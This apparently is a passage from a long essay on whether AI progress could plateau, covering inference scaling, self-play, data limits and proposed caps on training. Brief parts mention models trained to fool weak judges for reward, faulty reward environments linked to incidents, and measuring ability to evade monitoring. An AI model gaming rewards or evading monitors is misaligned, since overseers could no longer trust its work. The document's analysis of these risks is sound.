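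The last column of the table converts their average gains into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
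| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The mathematics result is shaky because it comes from only 12 problems, and the command-line figure extrapolates from a small increase in tokens. The method also overstates the models' performance, since it counted a problem as solved if any submission was right. Still, the differences between tests are too large to be noise. A model that doesn't know a medical fact gains nothing from thinking longer, whereas a model stuck on a proof can try another approach.

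Gains were steadiest on security tests, which measure an ability that regulators care a great deal about. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the unusually high limit of 50 million tokens.

Spending more on running GPT-5 lengthened its time horizon, but with diminishing returns. In the December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord read the costs off a METR chart of time horizon against spending. For tasks that take people about 45 minutes, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work, or roughly $10 a task. For two-hour tasks, it cost about $120 an hour, or $240 a task. Spending about 25 times as much per task made the time horizon 2.7 times as long, so each tenfold increase in spending roughly doubled the horizon.

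Extra money buys even less further along the curve. Ord calls a model saturated when a 10% rise in cost lengthens its time horizon by only 1%. At that rate, spending ten times as much lengthens the horizon by just 26%. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour on METR's chart, so by this estimate GPT-5 stops being cheaper than they are at a horizon of around two hours.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a reply to Ord, argues that these costs are much too high. Ord used the maximum each run was allowed to spend, but most successful runs stop well before that. GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, and frontier models typically cost about 3% as much as people on the tasks they complete at the edge of their ability. The reply is more convincing about price. If it is right, GPT-5's time horizon levels off at about 3.5 hours because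 more tokens stop helping, not because they cost too much.

The spending limit still matters to testers because a low limit makes a model fail long tasks that it could do. In the reply's data, GPT-5's horizon rises from about 30 seconds at the lowest limits to two hours at around $10 a task, and reaches 3.5 hours only at higher limits. Part of this rise occurs because longer tasks need more tokens, just as they need more hours from a person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from inference scaling.

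The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode...* reports that programming tests often limit spending to between $1 and $10 a task, even for work that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which AI has to rebuild whole programs, allows much more, and a single run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes a MirrorCode task that Epoch AI and METR think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 finished it in 14 hours for $251, so it would have failed with a $10 limit.

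### AI that improves its own supporting software

AI can also look for better methods itself. In 2025, researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own supporting software. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent and has it propose a change to its own code. It tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it if it works.

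The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, but after 80 rounds the agent's score on a software-repair test had risen from 20% to 50%. The changes to the agent included better tools for editing files and a step that compared several solutions before choosing one.

The starting agent was very basic, so the self-improvement is less striking than it looks. The best software that people had built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 53.6% in the survey's comparison. The two tests may not have used the same tasks, but the agent seems to have levelled off about where human engineers did. It found what the model could do with good support, and it did so without people, which would save a developer labour. The result did not show that the model could do much more than people had already got out of it.

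Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also introduced in 2025, improves algorithms instead of its own scaffold. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a second program scores each result, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

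A 1% saving is tiny compared with the threefold improvement in algorithms each year. Other attempts, such as those by the NanoGPT agents, have also run into limits. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving the training of a small language model. It found about 20 changes that together cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

These loops have the same weakness, because a frozen model proposes every change. Once it has used up its ideas, more rounds produce little. Random variation and a reliable score can take it further than its own judgement would, as AlphaEvolve's mathematical results show, but only where a program can do the scoring. If a developer may not train new models, faster training algorithms are also useless until the rule ends, though savings in running costs would help at once.

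### How far a frozen model could drift

Ruiloba Portilla compared models trained with different amounts of compute on a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 operations reached with 111,300 tokens. That is about 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the general ratio is about 25.

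Ord had worried that a model trained with 10^24 operations might, with enough inference compute, perform like one trained with 10^27. If matching each tenfold increase in training compute takes 25 times as much inference compute, closing that gap would take about 16,000 times as much, and the gains would stop well before that point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. So a model's weights limit how well it can perform, however long it thinks.

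If testers examined a model on an ordinary inference budget, a reasonable guess is that extra inference could improve it about as much as ten times the training compute would, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace. Light training might add as much again. But reasoning training works largely by helping models use longer reasoning, so the two gains overlap, and the total is probably closer to one year than two. These rough figures apply to tasks where extra thinking helps, and the gain on medical questions would be close to zero.

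Careful testing before release would leave much less room for later gains. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed. A better test would have found, on the first day, much of the ability that a model would seem to gain after release.

Computing power also limits how many copies can work at the higher level. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. If each used 20 times as many tokens, it could run only a million. A company would have to choose between many researchers at the tested level and fewer above it. This limits research as a whole, but it helps little if the danger comes from a single successful attempt at one task.

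The gap between a model's release score and its full ability may also be growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A human-level model tested on a small budget might therefore have more hidden ability than today's models do.

Testers can reduce the problem by measuring scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the model's real ability is higher, and the slope gives some idea of how much higher. Davidson and colleagues also suggest a safety margin, with precautions starting before ability reaches a dangerous level. Nobody knows how wide the margin should be. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up to their paper, concludes that there is too little data to forecast the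 gains and that researchers first need experiments on how well different techniques combine.

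## Training on self-generated data to pass human level

Longer reasoning can improve the output of a model with fixed weights only up to a point. A company that is allowed to train the model further can go beyond that point by having the model generate its own training data, even if people can't provide better examples.

AI that learned only by imitating people would probably level off near the best human work. In self-play, a system instead learns from data it generates by competing with itself or setting itself problems. Self-play has taken programs far past human level in board games, and whether it could do the same in AI research depends on how much that research resembles a board game.

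### How AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players

In March 2016 a program from the AI company DeepMind, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its training had started with the moves of human experts. A year later DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

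1. A neural network looks at the board and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, so its first moves are random too.
2. Before each move, a search program uses the network to look ahead 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It explores moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
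3. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing every move by search, until the rules determine a winner.
4. DeepMind's software then adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities get closer to the search's, and its estimates get closer to the actual results. The improved network goes back to step 2.

Suppose the network gives move A a 60% chance and move B only 10%. The search looks ahead, finds that A loses a group of stones, and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. Training then pushes the network's probability for B towards 75%. Next time the network favours B immediately, so the search can use its 0.4 seconds to look further ahead.

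Apart from a small term that stops the weights from growing too large, training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The search's probability for each move is π, the network's is p, and the sum is over all moves.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time limits used in the match with Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, a program of similar design that did use human data, 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 out of 60 games against top professionals.

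DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This is good evidence that imitation can hold a system back.

Most of the finished AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Because the search always played better than the network alone, the network could always learn from it.

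Go suits this method unusually well. The rules are exact, so the program can work out where any sequence of moves leads without real-world tests. The winner is unambiguous, so game results eventually reveal a network's mistakes in judging positions. AlphaGo Zero could also play quickly, at about 19 games per second. Even random play produces a winner, so the network can learn from the start. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, suggested trying similar techniques on other "structured problems", such as protein folding, but most research is much less structured than Go.

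### Amplification: the same loop without a winner

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a similar loop for tasks where nothing outside the system can score the answer. Their method is called iterated amplification:

1. A person takes a hard question, splits it into easier ones and gives each to a copy of the current model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
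3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the team moves on to harder questions.

The team of copies does the job that search does in AlphaGo Zero. The model can learn from the team as long as the team is at least slightly better than a single copy. A second model soon learns to imitate the way the person splits questions and combines answers, so the method needs little human time.

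For example, a person comparing two plans for a city's public transport might ask separate copies of the model about cost, reliability and which neighbourhoods each plan serves. Those copies could split their questions further. If all went well, the final model would approximate the judgement of a very large team of people.

The experiments covered only simple tasks with known answers, and a fixed program did the splitting in place of a person. In one task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied up to 63 times. Sixteen shuffles are the same as eight shuffles done twice, so the program could always halve the problem. Across the five tasks, the model learned from 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The results show that the loop can run stably without correct answers to learn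 from, but not that people can split up real research problems.

Errors can build up in this loop. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy slipped slightly at each level of the shuffle task, because a correct answer needs several correct answers from the level below. Suppose a model answers 99% of the simplest questions correctly, and each harder question needs two correct answers from the previous level. If the errors are independent, accuracy falls to 98% one level up and 72% five levels up. Checking answers against one another would help only with mistakes the copies don't share.

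Mistakes in how a question is split into smaller ones are harder to catch. If nobody thinks to ask whether poorer residents could afford the fares, a thousand copies could answer every smaller question correctly and still recommend the wrong plan, and the next model would learn to recommend it too. In Go, a lost game would eventually expose a similar blind spot.

### Language models that set their own problems

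Answers about computer programs can be checked almost as reliably as the result of a Go game, because a computer can run the programs. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs and then answer questions about them. It had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that matched a set of examples. Running the code showed whether each answer was right.

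The model also earned a reward for setting good problems. The reward was zero if the model always or never solved the problem, and otherwise one minus its success rate. A problem it solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75. This rule pushed the model towards problems it could only just solve.

Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems from existing collections, scored 48.6. Mathematics scores rose by 15 points, although the model had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

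Absolute Zero's title overstates its independence from human data, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. The method removed the need for new human-written problems only in the last stage of training. Its scores were also far below those of the best models of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about passing human level.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to longer tasks and a model with 30 billion weights. The model writes practice environments, such as small games or simulated office tools, along with a hint for each. Training rewards it more for environments that it can solve with the hint but not without it. Its average score on eight tests rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 when the same model trained on the best fixed set of environments. Scores rose by as much as 18 points on some reasoning puzzles,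 but by only about one point on competition mathematics.

SPADE still relied on people for variety, because a model that learns only from its own output tends to return to what it already knows. In each round, the model read passages from 15,000 human-written documents about mathematics and science before writing new games. Without these passages, a measure of variety fell from 0.68 to 0.04, or roughly from 68 distinct ideas per 100 new games to 4.

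Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested a purer version that starts from random weights. One network writes tiny programs, and another learns to predict their output. The first network earns a reward when its programs teach the second something that builds on what it has recently learned. The second network became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, although it had never trained on any of them. Its error followed the curve

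L = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is computing power, A and α are constants, and E is a floor that extra computing power cannot remove.

The floor exists because self-play cannot reveal facts such as which city is the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish such facts from general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, which a network can discover by itself. Their largest networks had fewer than 25 million weights, about a thousandth as many as SPADE's, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes. The researchers also used real text and DNA sequences to choose the training settings, though not to train the networks.

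Gains from self-generated data can fade quickly. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two small models on answers the models had labelled themselves. The larger model's mathematics score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds helped little or did harm. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes such stalls to loops that stop producing anything new for the model to learn, and recommends that systems seek out new information.

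### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

All of these language-model systems except the one that starts from random weights depend on a model that has already learned from people. Perhaps the extra training only makes that model more reliable at things it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the one behind Absolute Zero, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem.

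Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the originals caught up and then did better. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

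A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training might raise its success rate to 60%, which looks like a new skill to anyone who allows only one attempt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small model could already solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems it had seemed to learn through training. Longer training did add some real reasoning ability, though only a modest amount.

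Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training might stop at the original model's limits. A common method rewards each attempt by how much better it is than the average attempt at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. This never happens in Go, because one side always wins.

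They got past the limit with a little outside help. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems the model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The share of problems the models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve.

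The most capable model in the world has no stronger model to learn from, so it would need another kind of teacher, such as a team of its own copies working for a week. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning alone extended what a model could do. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would do the same.

The distinction between adding ability and improving reliability also matters less for long tasks. If a project has ten steps and a model gets each step right 20% of the time, it would complete the project about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, it would complete the project about once in three attempts. Improving reliability could therefore take a model well past human level on long tasks, even if it never learned a new kind of step.

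### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics offers the best test of whether a system that learned from people can surpass them, because a computer can check a proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Developers can therefore train a model on its own correct proofs without paying a mathematician to grade them.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next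 day. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it.

Other results from the same autumn needed different amounts of human help. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. They checked, simplified and explained the main ideas, which they credited entirely to AI.

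These models learned from human mathematics and went on to prove things that no person had proved, so learning from human work does not by itself keep a system at human level. In the accounts, mathematicians worked with the models or checked their work. The accounts are not evidence that self-play produced the results, and the companies may have relied heavily on expert demonstrations in training.

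A proof checker also does only part of a mathematician's job, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving. People chose the Riemann hypothesis and spent more than a century learning why it mattered. An AI that invented its own conjectures could prove millions of them without ever finding an interesting one.

In most other fields, models depend on judges that are easier to fool. Yu and colleagues had nine models judge 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge. Without a written list of criteria, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about as good as guessing. With a list, it rose to between 64% and 84%. These cases were deliberately difficult, but training would push a model toward them, since fooling the judge earns the same reward as doing good work.

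### The argument that AI will run out of good data

Some sceptics of a software intelligence explosion think a lack of data will stop it even if a lack of chips doesn't. They point out that AI has improved by using ever more data, and that much of the best data has come from human experts. Once AI is better than the experts, nobody will be able to write better examples.

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in September 2026, answered this argument by saying that a company doesn't need ever more data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments. He considers data quality a more serious concern. Until now, companies have improved it by filtering out bad text and paying experts for demonstrations, which both bring data closer to what he calls the "human-quality ceiling". To get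 above the ceiling, AI would have to create better data than any that exists, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each example, as in amplification.

Davidson expects the lack of human data to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would have taken four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer without human data, the first takes six months and the second 1.5 months, so the second is still much faster. He thinks the "paradigm tax" on newly invented techniques works in a similar way. He would be surprised if the two effects together made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

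People can often set and check problems that they can't solve, so data can improve beyond the best human work, as in the 2026 mathematics results. This part of the reply is convincing even to someone who doubts the rest. Davidson also notes that data quality has been approaching the ceiling in many fields, possibly without slowing AI progress, which would suggest that approaching it has only a small effect.

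The argument is weakest in assuming that losing human data slows every step by the same proportion. Estimates of r, the returns to research, come from years when companies could still improve their data by drawing on human expertise. Suppose a third of the measured gains in software efficiency came from better human data, and AI-generated data delivers only half as much for the same growth in research effort. An r of 1.2 would then fall to 1.0, and progress would no longer accelerate. Davidson accepts this reasoning for algorithms that work better in large training runs. He says that if progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r would halve, which could well prevent an explosion. Nobody has measured how much of past progress came from better human data, so his conclusion about data could be wrong.

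A reader commenting on the essay argues that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and that people develop it from a few examples, while today's AI needs many. If AI's discoveries make its judgement obsolete faster than it can learn new judgement, its research might stall before it learns as efficiently as people do. Davidson expects AI to be weak at learning from few examples early in an explosion, but thinks companies could work on that weakness directly.

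Davidson also concedes that a lack of data might delay the point at which AI can do AI research. Code is plentiful, but few records show how good researchers decide what to try. Companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. The data shortage would mainly postpone human-level AI, but it would also make a plateau below that level more likely.

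### Which skills can pass human level

The table compares kinds of work by how an AI could find out whether it had done well.

| Work | What checks the result | Cost of a check | Without new human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and similar games | The rules | Almost nothing | Far above human level |
| Formal proofs of known problems | A proof checker | Low | Can pass human level |
| Programs with thorough tests | Running the tests | Low | Probably can pass human level |
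| Making small AI models cheaper to train | A short training run | A few chip-days | Possible, but gains have levelled off in tests |
| Making the largest models better | A very large training run | Up to millions of chip-days | Slow, because checks are scarce |
| Choosing which research to pursue | The success of later work | Months or years | No good evidence yet |
| Facts about the world | Observation | Varies | Impossible without new observations |

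AI research covers several of these rows. Experimental code and reductions in the cost of training a given model can both be checked, so a company could train AI on these tasks much as Absolute Zero trained on programs. The company in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips for experiments, would need just over a year to run as many tests as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days, if each test were a millionth the size of a final training run. If each test had to be 1% of the size of the final run, the company would need about 12,000 years.

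Small tests can also give the wrong answer, as they did for the scaling rule that researchers replaced in 2022. A model trained mainly on small experiments might become very good at improving small models but only fairly good at improving large ones.

The hardest part of research to check is the choice of direction. Yu and colleagues consider designing a reward for novelty or scientific impact an unsolved problem, partly because the value of a line of work may become clear only after many experiments. AI agents also failed at choosing directions when they had to answer open-ended research questions on their own. Even so, a company could keep training on the work that can be checked, which includes most of what makes existing models cheaper to build and run. AI could remain at or below human level in research judgement for years while the cost of each AI researcher kept falling.

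## What happens when only some causes of progress are capped

A company that is not allowed to increase one input to AI progress will put more into the others. A limit on chips makes better algorithms more valuable, and a limit on one stage of training makes the other stages more valuable. How much of the lost progress the company recovers depends on how well the uncapped inputs can replace the capped one.

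### A limit on the size of training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts by limiting training compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would not need approval, and people could go on using existing AI.

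Suppose the treaty stopped there and left research alone. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run at the limit would match a run of 10^26 operations today, which is enough for a leading model. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The wait would be longer if many algorithmic gains appear only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

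Limiting the size of the final training run also reduces the compute needed for each near-frontier experiment, because the size of these experiments depends on the size of the largest run. Automated research may be limited by how many of them it can run. The company in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips for experiments, could run about 400 a year at 1% of the size of its final run. If a treaty cut that final run to a hundredth of its size, the same chips could run about 40,000 a year at 1% of the new size. So a cap on training runs alone could remove the bottleneck that people hope will slow automated researchers down.

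In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero objects to caps on single training runs because they do not control the speed of algorithmic progress. Calero would limit the total computing power a company uses for research and development, tax what it uses below that limit, and keep a cap on single training runs only as a backstop.

Scher and colleagues go further and restrict the research itself, because better algorithms could keep making AI more capable under a cap on training. They would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Approved runs between the two thresholds could use only known methods, so finding a new algorithm would be of little use. They would also ban groups of more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Even that limit would still allow many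 discoveries, since half of the improvements Barnett studied needed no more than 8 such chips.

The research ban is therefore the part of the draft that matters most for a plateau, but it would be weakest once AI reached human level. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Human-level AI would have them too, and the draft lets people keep running existing models. Dickens similarly argues that if a pause comes late, one person in a garage with the latest model might be able to do work that once took a team of PhDs. Scher and colleagues say their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI would make it less effective.

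### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting a measurement, perplexity, instead of an input. Perplexity describes how uncertain a language model is about text it has never seen. Before each token of a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Testers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token and average this over the passage. The result is the log-perplexity, or pre-training loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 in natural logarithms and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

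Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects more of them at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. AI capability would then level off at each limit until the limit was raised.

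A cap on perplexity closes the main gap in a compute cap, because it covers better algorithms and data as well as more chips. A company that found a way to pre-train with half the compute would only reach the limit sooner. But the cap doesn't cover anything done after pre-training, and Pachocki lists this gap among the proposal's difficulties.

Much past AI progress came from causes that a limit on pre-training loss would leave uncapped. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with most of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on how low loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

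Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, the rule would have blocked GPT-4.5 and little else at OpenAI until the end of 2025, and reasoning models would have arrived on schedule. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may partly be an artefact of the company's measurement method, and OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

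In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would have continued under a cap on perplexity. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the underlying pre-trained network, then fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that perplexity and its release date. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A perplexity cap would therefore have left about 52% of the progress, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

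Epoch AI estimates that the trend for all leading models, open and closed, is 16.6 points a year. If 52% of that growth continued under a cap, scores would rise by about 43 points in five years, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to closed models under an actual cap, where it could be wrong in either direction. The models come from a period when companies were free to improve both stages of training. Under a cap, companies would move people and chips to the second stage, which should speed it up. But reinforcement learning may stop producing gains without better pre-trained models to start from. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this unclear, but think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman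 AI researcher. That AI could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the cap.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, since it misses the gains from reinforcement learning and is easy to game. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

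Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose one token in a hundred contains some unusual symbol, and a company trains its model to give those tokens a probability of one in a billion, where an ordinary model would give one in ten. The log-perplexity rises by about 0.18, nine times the width of the range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities. The model loses almost no capability if it can do its work without the symbol.

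Some changes would raise perplexity without any intent to cheat, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which Larsen and colleagues mention. Token size also affects perplexity. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their perplexity per token is lower and they would look closer to any limit. A company could move away from the limit by using longer tokens, but testers can easily prevent this by adjusting for token size, as Ivanov did.

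Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the cap would shift progress towards the riskier method, and a model held at the agreed perplexity could be less safe than the one it replaced.

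Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because slower progress is valuable and developers could tighten the rule later. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on pre-training algorithms. Scher and colleagues added the same restriction to their cap on compute. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on overall ability would cover reinforcement learning, but developers could still make each copy cheaper to run.

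### A minimum share of computing power for customers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limits on how companies use their chips. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and publish the results of that research. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power used directly for that purpose.

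Research and development took roughly 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Cutting that to an effective floor of 10% would be a sevenfold reduction. The group's model predicts that a tenfold cut would make progress take about six times as long, so a sevenfold cut would slow it somewhat less.

The rule fixes a share of computing power, not an amount, so the slowdown would shrink over time unless regulators kept raising the floor. If a company's computing power grew 3.75-fold a year, the recent rate from better hardware and higher spending, then after a year and a half the remaining 10% would provide as much computing power as the original 74% did. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure AI's abilities and adjust the shares accordingly.

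The group also points out several ways around the rule. Companies could generate training data before it took effect and use it later. People would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, which would let companies do more with the remaining share. An outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to produce training data or attempt practice tasks, and sell the graded results back. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of running the model on practice tasks, so this would look like ordinary customer use. Companies could also train on their customers' conversations. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

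Those promises would not cover ideas. At human level, customers could use the AI to do AI research. If OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, renting out 70% of that capacity would give customers 14 million AI workers. If one in a thousand worked on AI research, customers would have 14,000 AI researchers, more than the human research staff of any leading company. Customers would be short of chips for large experiments, but many improvements need only small ones. A company could then adopt whatever its customers published.

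The floor for safety research has a similar gap. A company that used the required share for capability research would pay the whole cost, while its competitors would also get the benefit. This removes most of the temptation to cheat, so officials would not have to decide which projects count as safety. But any capability gain from honest safety work would still reach every developer at once and raise the level of the whole field.

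### A delay before new models may do research

The AI Futures Project expects fixed shares of computing power to gain most of their extra time while AI's abilities are still fairly low, when a slowdown is least useful. Its alternative would let companies use a model for AI research only some months after it finishes training, perhaps nine. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones.

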